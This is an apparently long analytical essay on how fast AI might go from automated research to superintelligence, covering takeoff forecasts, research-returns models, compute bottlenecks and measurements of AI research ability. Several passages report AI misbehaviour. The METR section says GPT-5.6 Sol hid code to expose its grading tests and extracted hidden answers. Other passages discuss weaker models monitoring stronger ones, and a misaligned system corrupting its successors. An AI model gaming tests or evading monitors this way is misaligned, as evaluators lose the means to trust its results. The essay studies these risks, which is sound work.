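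Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that a slow decline might reverse or turn into a sudden crisis. He objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only the feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out organised opposition and social conflict, which have redirected earlier technologies. He adds that the expectation of advanced AI could itself cause an upheaval, much as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will. This is a fair complaint about any story in which society doesn't resist, but Christiano's includes populist movements for reform and countries that try to stop. He thinks the movements would mostly aim at the wrong things and the countries would lose out to their rivals. He and Jedlička disagree about how strong competition between countries would be, which nobody has measured in a world like this.

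### Three dates compared

In the Forethought note, Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill consider scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They expect earlier automation to bring a faster takeoff, so the columns below run roughly from fast to slow. For concentration of power, each author guessed the chance that fewer than 20 people would end up controlling almost all the world's resources within about a century, assuming AI itself doesn't take over.

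| | By end of 2027 | By end of 2035 | By end of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning before the critical point | Little, because abilities rise rapidly once research is automated | More, with a slower takeoff and side effects such as AI propaganda already visible | Most, after decades of experience with AI |
| Who leads | Very likely one of today's leading American companies | Probably America, perhaps through new companies or a government project, with a substantial chance of China | America and China about equally likely |
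| Spread of AI through the economy | Limited outside software | AI at least as good as today's has had about a decade to spread | Deep and long established |
| Trusted AI labour for safety work | Available only briefly before superintelligence | Probably available for longer | Possibly large amounts of human-level labour during the takeoff |
| Chance of extreme concentration of power | 20–24% | 14–20% | 20–25% |
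| Safeguards that can exist | Techniques that are ready now, with no binding international agreement and no major American government spending on AI safety | Governments that are used to AI and have tools for better decisions and stronger biodefence | Treaties, if takeoff leaves time for them, and a mature field of AI safety in China |

The table's columns differ in both arrival date and takeoff speed. How widely AI has spread and who is in the lead depend mostly on the date, while the amount of trusted AI labour available depends mostly on the speed. If AI research became fully automated in 2045 and superintelligence followed a month later, society would be much better prepared than in 2027, but safety researchers would still have only a month of help from human-level AI.

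That help matters because many plans for preventing a takeover use weaker AI, which people have good reason to trust, to control stronger AI. The weaker system monitors the stronger one, grades its work during training, looks for holes in important computer systems and assists with alignment research. This works less well as the capability gap between the two grows. At Agent-4's pace of a year of algorithmic progress every week, a model that researchers had spent a month testing would be about four years of progress behind by the time they trusted it.

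Taylor's guess at the risk that a tiny group ends up with all the power is almost the same for automation in 2027 and in 2045, but most of the risk comes from America in the first case and China in the second. If automation comes by 2027, she gives America an 85% chance of a decisive strategic advantage, and a 22% risk of a coup if it gets one. Together, these account for about 19 of the 24 percentage points in her total. For 2045, she thinks America is less likely to dominate and much less prone to a coup, so it contributes only two or three points. Nearly all the rest comes from China, which she gives a 50% chance of dominating, with about an even chance that a tiny group would then hold all the power. She and MacAskill describe the calculation as rough and say that estimates made on a different day could easily have changed its result, so the shift from America to China is more informative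 than the totals.

The speed of takeoff also affects which preparations are worth making. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, whoever has the first AI to take off very fast controls the whole process. A sensible developer could do everything right without lobbying a government, provided it had worked out the technical details beforehand. In a slow takeoff there are many developers and a stream of new technologies, so the ability to steer governments and companies matters more. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a taxonomy of AI dangers, much of the protection against gradual disempowerment would have to come after AI is in use. That means managing how AI enters society and making sure that people who lose their jobs can still afford to live, though neither measure would have stopped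 Agent-4.

### Why early arrival and fast takeoff may go together

Taylor and MacAskill expect later takeoffs to be slower, partly on the basis of another piece of Forethought research, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. Of the three feedback loops in AI development, improving software is the fastest, because better algorithms can run immediately on existing chips. Improving chip design is slower, because manufacturers have to make the new chips. Expanding chip production is the slowest, because it requires building factories and the machines in them.

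Software is also the easiest loop to automate, because the research is done almost entirely on computers, whereas a chip factory needs construction crews, technicians and a long chain of suppliers. An early intelligence explosion would probably run on software, then, which is also the fastest loop. If better software can't sustain an explosion by itself, the explosion would start later, once AI can also design chips or run factories, and would go more slowly. Taylor and MacAskill think this would favour China, which may be better at expanding industrial production rapidly.

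The other, simpler reason is that if AI research is harder to automate and improve than expected, both the timeline and the takeoff are likely to be longer. Suppose we expect full automation of AI research to take two more years of work, and superintelligence another six months after that. If every step turns out to be four times harder, automation is eight years away and the takeoff lasts two years. The difficulty needn't change by the same factor at both stages, but it is likely to change in the same direction.

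In this second argument, a late arrival is evidence that progress is hard, so the reason for the delay matters. If governments agreed to pause or a war cut off the supply of chips, the delay would be little evidence of how hard the remaining research is. Takeoff could still be fast once work resumed, and might even be faster if companies had kept building data centres during a pause. Postponing AI therefore doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff, though people who want one could use the extra time to prepare.

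### What points the other way

A later and slower transition also has dangers. AI might make engineered pandemics easier to create years before superintelligence could prevent them, and every extra year gives someone another chance to start one. Great powers may also be especially likely to go to war in the run-up to superintelligence. That risk could fall once one country is far ahead, or once several have used AI to negotiate a stable peace. Taylor suggests that in a very sudden takeoff, the losing side might not realise it had a reason to fight until it was too late.

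Even so, Taylor and MacAskill both think the effect is small. Taylor puts the chance of a catastrophe of this kind, excluding AI takeover and extreme concentration of power, at 3% if automation comes by 2027 and 5% if it comes by 2045. MacAskill's figures are 1.5% and 4.5%. Over the eighteen years between those dates, both increases average less than a fifth of a percentage point a year. The figures already allow for the better defences against biological weapons that a later transition would probably bring. Someone who expects little progress on those defences should give the danger more weight.

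Today's AI may be unusually safe. Current models first learn from an enormous amount of human writing and pick up a detailed understanding of what people value, which should make it easier to train them to act on those values. Taylor and MacAskill contrast this with an AI that learned from scratch to win strategy games such as *StarCraft*, which might have no grasp of human aims. If superintelligence arrives soon, it will probably be developed from models trained on text, but by 2045 researchers may have switched to a method that lacks this advantage.

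The two authors consider this the most convincing reason to think takeover is less likely on short timelines, though they still expect longer timelines to carry less risk overall. How reassuring it is depends on whether the early advantage survives later training. Agent-4 also descends from models trained on human text and understands what OpenBrain wants, but its later training on difficult tasks leaves it with other aims. If companies rely more on such training, even an early superintelligence could lose much of the benefit of starting with human text.

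## Could automated AI research compress years of progress into months?

A software-driven takeoff requires AI research to keep speeding up once AI is doing it. The mathematician I. J. Good made the original argument in 1965 (quoted in Ord 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

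"Unquestionably" is too strong. Good's argument shows that each machine could build a better one, but not how much better or how long the work would take. If every improvement is harder to find than the last, progress could fade even with no people involved. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this point directly against Good in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They also avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. Two of them explain why in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI abilities. Some people use the term for any case of AI helping to improve AI, and others only when AI needs no human help.

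### Returns to research effort

Suppose AI does all the research at a company with a fixed stock of chips. When software efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, which speeds up the search for further improvements. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each doubling takes more research than the one before.

The returns to research effort, $r$, determine which of these effects is stronger. $r$ is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input (all the research done so far) doubles once. If $r$ is 2, doubling cumulative research doubles efficiency twice. Each doubling of efficiency needs $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the previous one, but the company has twice as many AI researchers to do it, so it takes $2^{1/r}/2$ times as long. Here is what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

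| Returns to research effort | Months taken by each of the first five doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $r=2$ | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | 17 months |
| $r=1$ | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 2.5 years |
| $r=0.5$ | 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 | 15.5 years |

Progress accelerates when $r$ is above 1 and slows when it is below. At $r=2$, doubling times shrink so quickly that any number of doublings would fit into 21 months. Nobody expects this to happen, because software must eventually run into physical limits, and $r$ will fall below 1 before software reaches them. The practical question is how far software can improve before then.

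Two 2025 reports for Forethought tried to estimate this. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson looked at past progress in several kinds of software and thought $r$ was more likely than not to be above 1. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range for $r$ of 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2, along with guesses about how much full automation would initially speed up research and how much room software has left to improve. They estimated about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten.

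*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) uses the same model. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, co-wrote it, as did Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper relies on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central values for $r$ in three subfields of AI run from 1.2 to 1.9. The paper assumes that the first doubling after full automation takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace. Using the average of the three estimates, each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth would take about five weeks.

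Most of the compression comes late. Those 17 months contain nine doublings, which would take about 40 months at today's pace, so by the end of them the company is only about two years ahead of that pace. If nothing slowed progress, the next nine doublings would take about six weeks. The fastest part of the curve is therefore the furthest from anything researchers have observed. Economists have checked models of this kind only against growth of a few per cent a year.

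The estimates of $r$ are also imprecise. For two of the three subfields, the 90% range includes values below 1, and one of these ranges runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in a field, a crude proxy. Computing power also grew rapidly over the same period, so some gains attributed to better software may have come from more chips. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them could raise $r$.

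Even a reliable value of $r$ wouldn't settle the speed. Chan and his co-authors use the equation

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

where $A$ is software quality, $E$ is research labour, $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and $\lambda$ measures how much a company gains from having more researchers at once. In this equation $r$ is $\lambda/\beta$. The averages they use are 1.40 for $\lambda$ and 1.01 for $\beta$. A $\lambda$ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. That is surprising, because economists usually assume that $\lambda$ is at most 1, since researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With $\lambda$ at 1 and the same $r$, each doubling would take 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17.

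But their calculation also starts from today's pace, so it leaves out the speedup from replacing a few thousand human researchers with a far larger AI workforce under full automation. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's chips could already run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, if AI with expert ability needed no more computing power than today's models.

### How *AI 2027* gets to superintelligence in a year

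The takeoff in *AI 2027* rests on a different calculation, which Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) set out in full in *Takeoff Forecast*. They assume that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and estimate how long people would then take to reach superintelligence without help from AI or extra computing power. Their estimate includes two milestones along the way. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which can do the whole job of the best human researcher, faster and in many copies. The second is a superintelligent AI researcher, which is vastly better at the job than any person.

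To allow for AI's help, they divide each of these times by the research progress multiplier. The multiplier is 5 when the superhuman coder arrives, 25 at the superhuman AI researcher, 250 at the superintelligent AI researcher and 2,000 at superintelligence. Because it rises during each step, dividing each step's time by the geometric mean of the multiplier's starting and ending values (the square root of their product) gives a rough version of the sum.

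| Step | Time for people alone | Multiplier, start to end | Geometric mean | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 11 | about 4 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 79 | about 3 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 707 | about 2 months |

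The total is about nine months. The authors' own simulation gives a median of about a year, with superintelligence in April 2028. Part of the gap arises because research is slowest at the start of each step, when AI helps least, so the company spends more of its time there than the geometric mean implies. If the multiplier rises by a steady percentage as the work gets done, the total is about ten months.

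The rest comes mainly from uncertainty. The 80% interval runs from 2.3 to 380 years for the 19-year step, and from 2.4 to a million years for the 95-year step. If a step is easier than expected, it can save only the few months it would have taken, but a harder one can add decades. When the simulation draws many possible values and adds up the steps, the slow draws push the median total above the sum of the three medians. They also widen the forecast, whose 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100.

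Nearly all the speed comes from the rising multiplier. The three steps add up to 118 years of human work. If the multiplier stayed at five, they would take almost 24 years. If it rose to 25 and stopped, they would take about five. A reader can therefore accept that AI will soon make research several times faster and still reject the one-year takeoff, which needs research to become hundreds of times faster.

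Kokotajlo and Lifland had little data to base these multipliers on. They guessed that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast, but set the overall multiplier at 5 because people would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and work out what the results mean. The multiplier of 25 comes mostly from asking AI researchers about hypothetical situations. When they published a revised model in December 2025, they added a note that the original relied substantially on intuitive judgement, which they thought was unavoidable given how little evidence exists.

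### Does the slowest task limit everything else?

A speed-up of several hundred times leaves almost no room for tasks that AI can't accelerate. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the limit. If AI makes a share $p$ of the work $s$ times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

If AI did 90% of the research work instantly, research would be only ten times as fast, because the other 10% would take as long as before. For research to be 250 times as fast, the tasks that AI can't speed up would have to take no more than 0.4% of the original time.

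The essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* argues that AI research is too varied for automation to compress years of progress into months. Besides designing and running experiments, people clean data, build tests for new models, manage training runs and check for safety problems. Some of these jobs will be harder to automate than others. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a system that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. The essay adds that in practice this limit often starts to matter when engineers try to make a system just twice as fast.

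Kokotajlo and Lifland had already answered a version of this objection. They argued that even if running experiments takes up half of researchers' time and AI can't shorten it, AI that was far better at choosing experiments could still more than double the pace of research, because researchers would learn more from each experiment. The essay's author replied that this works when progress is the product of two factors, but real research has many parts, and strength in one doesn't so easily make up for weakness in another. Choosing good experiments is also an advanced skill, which AI will probably acquire late.

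Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, commented that the "superhuman AI researcher" milestone would probably require an AI to compete with the best people at basically everything except vision. If so, few slow human tasks would be left at that stage, and the essay's author accepted that the objection came mostly from misunderstanding the milestones. But if the milestone is that demanding, the forecast's estimate that it would take four years of human work to get there from a superhuman coder looks more doubtful.

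The same problem can appear inside the technology itself. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training method made of two procedures, only one of which AI can improve. If each accounts for half the cost, eliminating the cost of one only halves the total. Some procedures are also close to their limit. Code that uses chips at 50% efficiency, for example, can at most double its output. AI might therefore produce a burst of growth that looks like the start of an explosion but stops when the easy gains run out.

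### Not enough chips for experiments

Greenblatt also argued that the essay had neglected computing power. He asked readers to imagine a billion copies of each of the world's 1,000 best mathematicians, all thinking 1,000 times faster than normal. If mathematics needs no computers, they should make it advance more than 1,000 times as fast. But the same number of AI researchers would have to share the company's chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and his co-authors cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024, and final training runs used 10%.

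In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, using changes in the relative prices of the two. Their results were inconclusive. The answer depends largely on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the biggest models. If they do, better software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion, according to Chan and his co-authors' summary of the evidence.

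Better algorithms may not let a company run more useful experiments on the same chips, even if they reduce the computing power needed to train a given model. Suppose an idea must be tested at one-hundredth the size of the largest training run for the result to be useful. If the company uses the better algorithms to train a more capable model on the same chips, its largest run takes as much computing power as before, and so does each useful test. The company can then do no more tests a year than before, however many AI researchers are available to run them.

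There is some evidence that small experiments can mislead. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains in big training runs but fairly modest ones in small runs, so a team with few chips might have missed its value. But researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and better methods might let them predict more. AI could also look for improvements that need fewer experiments or none. The shortage of chips is probably the most serious obstacle to a one-year takeoff, since adding more AI researchers doesn't remove it and nobody yet knows how small a useful experiment can be.

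Data could run short as well. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and coding, models now learn from their own attempts, because a computer can quickly check whether they succeeded. This method suits much of AI research, since an AI system can change some code and test whether the results improve. It suits biology less well, because answers often require slow and costly laboratory work.

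### Training takes time

The longest training runs now take three months or more, and an AI that thinks 50 times faster than a person still has to wait for its successor to finish training. The last step in the *AI 2027* calculation takes about two months, less than one such run. When the AI Futures Project added training time to its forecasting model in August 2026, the predicted takeoff became slower.

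Ord's paper examines this delay mathematically. He calls the time needed to go from one AI system to its improved successor the generation time. In an early model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers work on making computers faster, and they themselves run on those computers. The first doubling of speed takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so speed becomes infinite after four years. This requires the generation time to shrink towards zero. If it can't fall below some minimum, a company can fit only a finite number of generations into any period, and infinite progress is impossible.

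Even if each generation of AI takes a minimum time to build, progress could still be very fast. Suppose that every three months an AI system with ability $A$ builds a successor with ability $A+A^2$. Starting from 1, ability would rise to 2, 6, 42 and, by the end of the year, 1,806. Real systems need not follow this rule, but it illustrates that the speed of a takeoff depends on how much each generation improves on the last, as well as on how many generations the delay allows.

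Companies may also be able to avoid part of the delay by continuing to improve an existing model after its main training, or by using more efficient methods to reach a given ability with a shorter training run. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach could go. A two-month final step would probably need both approaches.

### New ideas and narrow skills

Ord has broader doubts. In July 2026 he told Wiblin that AI improving itself probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he finds the possibility credible. Much depends on what drives AI progress. If it comes mostly from hill climbing, making small changes to existing methods and keeping whatever works, current models might be able to do it. But progress may also need rare creative ideas, such as connectionism, the approach of building intelligence from networks of simple units. AI hasn't yet shown that it can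 produce such ideas.

He also thinks models are less capable than they seem. He expects at least one blatant error in every hour of conversation with them, plus others that only a specialist would notice. Models learn to give answers that users find convincing, so their mistakes may become harder to detect rather than rarer as they improve. A company that trusted them to run its research could waste time on results that looked better than they were.

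Kokotajlo and Lifland did allow for missing ideas. They gave a 30% chance that getting from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher would be a scientific problem rather than an engineering one, and guessed that people would need about five years to solve it. A multiplier of 5 would cut that to one year. But this assumes that a superhuman coder speeds up the search for a new idea as much as other research. If the idea has to come from a person, faster coding might help much less.

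Even a successful intelligence explosion might not immediately produce AI that could do everything. Ord compares a superintelligence trained inside a data centre to an exceptionally bright new graduate. It might be the best applicant for an entry-level job in any profession and still lack the experience to run Apple. He guesses that reaching senior-level competence could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. Many copies could pool what they learned, but they would still have to wait for events to happen before learning from them.

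Cunningham and his co-authors also distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI could become superhuman at coding, mathematics and other work that is easy to check while improving slowly at everything else. That might be enough to produce Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, but Agent-5 also has to win over officials and master office politics. If only narrow abilities improved quickly, this later part of the story would be less likely, unless the AI used its research ability to find better ways of learning the skills it lacked.

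Ord thinks even a weaker acceleration could be dangerous. If AI builds its own successors, one misaligned system could deliberately corrupt all the later ones. Larger jumps between models would also give society less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately capable systems. Both dangers could arise even if the acceleration lasted only a year or two.

### Are the feedback loops strong enough yet?

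Cunningham and his co-authors have tried to test whether the acceleration is already self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up without any more people or chips. Their calculation follows one pass through a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and the extra effort produces better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if the loop boosts progress by more than diminishing returns slow it.

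They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On past trends, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that doubling efficiency requires doubling effort. For progress to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain must therefore double research effort, or increase it by about 15% per point.

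The actual figure appears to be lower. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. Over roughly the same period, reported productivity gains among its engineers rose from about nothing to a factor of four, or around 9% per point. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency would raise research effort by only about half, and progress would fade without more people or chips. Cunningham and his co-authors think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, so the true figure is probably lower still. They conclude that the loops aren't yet strong enough, but seem to be getting stronger.

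That conclusion could easily change. The 9% is an average, and the gains have probably been larger for recent models. If the whole fourfold increase had come with the last eight points, the figure would be about 17%, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. One estimate they cite has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year rather than threefold. If that is right and research effort grew no faster than they assume, the threshold falls to about 7%, below even the 9% average. At the slowest rate they cite for the largest models, 2.5-fold a year, the threshold rises to about 18%.

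The two September papers also use values for the returns to research that are hard to reconcile. Cunningham and his co-authors use 1 for labour and computing power together. Chan and his co-authors use 1.2 to 1.9 for labour alone, although increasing one input should normally achieve less than increasing both. METR's note on the Cunningham paper calls the calibration "very loose" and says its two authors can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

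Chan and his co-authors largely accept the finding that AI hasn't crossed the threshold, but say newer systems are probably getting close and the existing evidence is consistent with an explosion once AI research is fully automated. Forecasters were more doubtful in August 2025, before the latest coding agents. In a small METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, who have exceptional records of accurate predictions, gave a median of 8%.

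AI companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing figures they already have or could collect. Cunningham and his co-authors would most like to know how fast algorithms are improving inside the companies and how research budgets are split between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. They also ask what share of technical advances comes from AI. Chan and his co-authors want governments to consider requiring companies to report such figures, because a company could automate much of its research before anyone outside noticed.

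## How much of AI research can AI systems do now?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that by mid-2026 AI systems were writing most of its code and could carry out a well-specified experiment at least as well as a skilled person. It also reports that they were much weaker at deciding which experiments were worth running. Anthropic is describing its own product, and outside researchers have been able to test only parts of these claims.

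### Measuring ability by the length of a task

METR's time horizon is the best-known outside measure of what AI can do without help. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. It then runs the model six times on every task and fits a curve to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. For a model with a 50% horizon of $h$, the chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$ is

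$$\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}$$

where $b$ sets how steeply success falls. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is 50%. If $b$ is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, so the task has to be a quarter as long as one with even odds. A model with a 50% horizon of eight hours would then have an 80% horizon of two hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work alone, as people often assume, and that models usually finish several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate at a model's horizon is an average across tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third and gives mixed results on the rest.

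The first four rows of the table come from *Time Horizon 1.1*, in which METR (2026) recalculated its earlier results with more tasks. Lee (2026) reports the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
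| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | too long to measure reliably |

METR corrected a modelling mistake in March 2026, so the January figures aren't strictly comparable with the later ones. The correction is far too small to explain the growth, but the exact growth rate is less certain. METR found that the time horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. With its older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. Changing the tasks also raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and cut one GPT-4 version's by 57%.

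### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

METR warns against relying on any measurement above 16 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its January set would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the other lengths. To find where a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR also needs tasks that the model fails, and the best models now fail very few. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which is why its interval is so wide. Lee concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

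Cheating makes this worse. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. On one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting the cheating attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because this removed all the data for several of the long tasks. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. Relying partly on other test results from OpenAI, it judged that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals and couldn't fully automate AI research.

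The lowest figure is probably the most useful for judging how much research the model could do, because a company gains nothing from an experiment with a fake result. But the figure may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheats because cheating is easy might have solved some of the same tasks honestly if it had to.

In November, METR released a replacement with much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially. The models did much worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical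 arguments.

### Research with and without a clear score

Most of METR's earlier tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check the answers. The tasks involve no other people or AI agents, and a mistake rarely has lasting consequences. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that we can therefore learn "almost nothing" from them about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He also objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people.

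METR accepts much of this. Its testers have no background in the projects they work on, so an eight-hour task is one that would take a new hire eight hours and might take an experienced employee much less. Models also do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it. But METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, even where the horizons were very different. Witkin's criticism is therefore stronger against treating a horizon as a measure of useful work than against the claim that models are improving quickly.

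AI can do well at research tasks that have a clear score. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast. The starting code had a lot of room for improvement, so real training runs wouldn't speed up nearly as much.

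In another Anthropic project, a team of Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which is an open problem in AI safety. The score was the share of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's full ability that they closed. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000, and designed all the experiments themselves. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

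In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research that has no ready-made score. They gave agents using Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome. Two cases can't establish how often agents fail at this kind of work, but these agents failed where METR's and Anthropic's evidence would lead us to expect.

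Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement directly. It took 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A separate Claude model, given the session's outcome, compared the suggestions with the researcher's choice. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64%.

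These percentages make the models look better than they are because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when researchers had chosen badly. When it repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is more informative than the 64%, though it still depends on one Claude model's ratings of others.

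In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Models could be getting better mainly at work that is easy to check, which would explain why benchmark scores have risen anyway. If he is right, those scores are probably a poor guide to how much of a researcher's job AI can take over.

### How much faster do people work with AI?

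METR ran a trial in early 2025 to measure whether AI made experienced open-source developers faster. METR chose at random which of their tasks they could use AI on. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. This may be partly because they weren't used to the tools, which were also much weaker than today's.

METR later estimated that AI made developers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. This is probably too low, because by then many developers didn't want to work without AI. If they withhold the tasks they would most dislike doing by hand, the trial leaves out the ones AI helps with most. According to Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, this preference eventually made a randomised trial impossible. METR turned to surveys instead, and respondents reported being about twice as productive with AI.

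In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the real figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's use of an earlier staff survey. It pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and recommended asking more people and offering them a finer range of answers. It also objected that, in arguing its case, Anthropic had concentrated on full automation and overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before then.

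Anthropic's records of merged code don't depend on anyone's memory. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. But more code doesn't mean equally more research. Kwa uses a standard economic model to estimate the difference, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. If researchers used to spend a share $\beta$ of their time coding and now produce $M$ times as much code, their total output rises by a factor of

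$$U=M^{\beta}$$

With half their time spent on coding and 8 times as much code, $U$ is about 2.8. Kwa's central estimate is lower, around 2.5, because AI probably speeds up routine code more than the code that matters most.

The result could be lower still if AI writes longer code to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the estimate is very uncertain. If the same is true at Anthropic, useful code has risen only about 4.4-fold, and researchers' output has roughly doubled. Some of the extra code may also be for things nobody would have bothered to build before, such as a web page for viewing a single experiment.

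Kwa's calculation is also relevant to the argument from Amdahl's law. If coding was half the job and the other half strictly limited progress, researchers could at most double their output and would have no use for more than twice as much code. Yet they are producing 8 times as much. So either more code can partly make up for the slower parts of research, or much of the new code is nearly worthless. Kwa thinks the first explanation is more likely, but Anthropic hasn't published the data on code quality needed to tell.

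If a company's researchers each got 2.5 times as much done, its research would speed up by less than that, because experiments also need chips. Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. By this formula, if labour rises 2.5 times and computing power stays the same, research goes about 1.7 times as fast.

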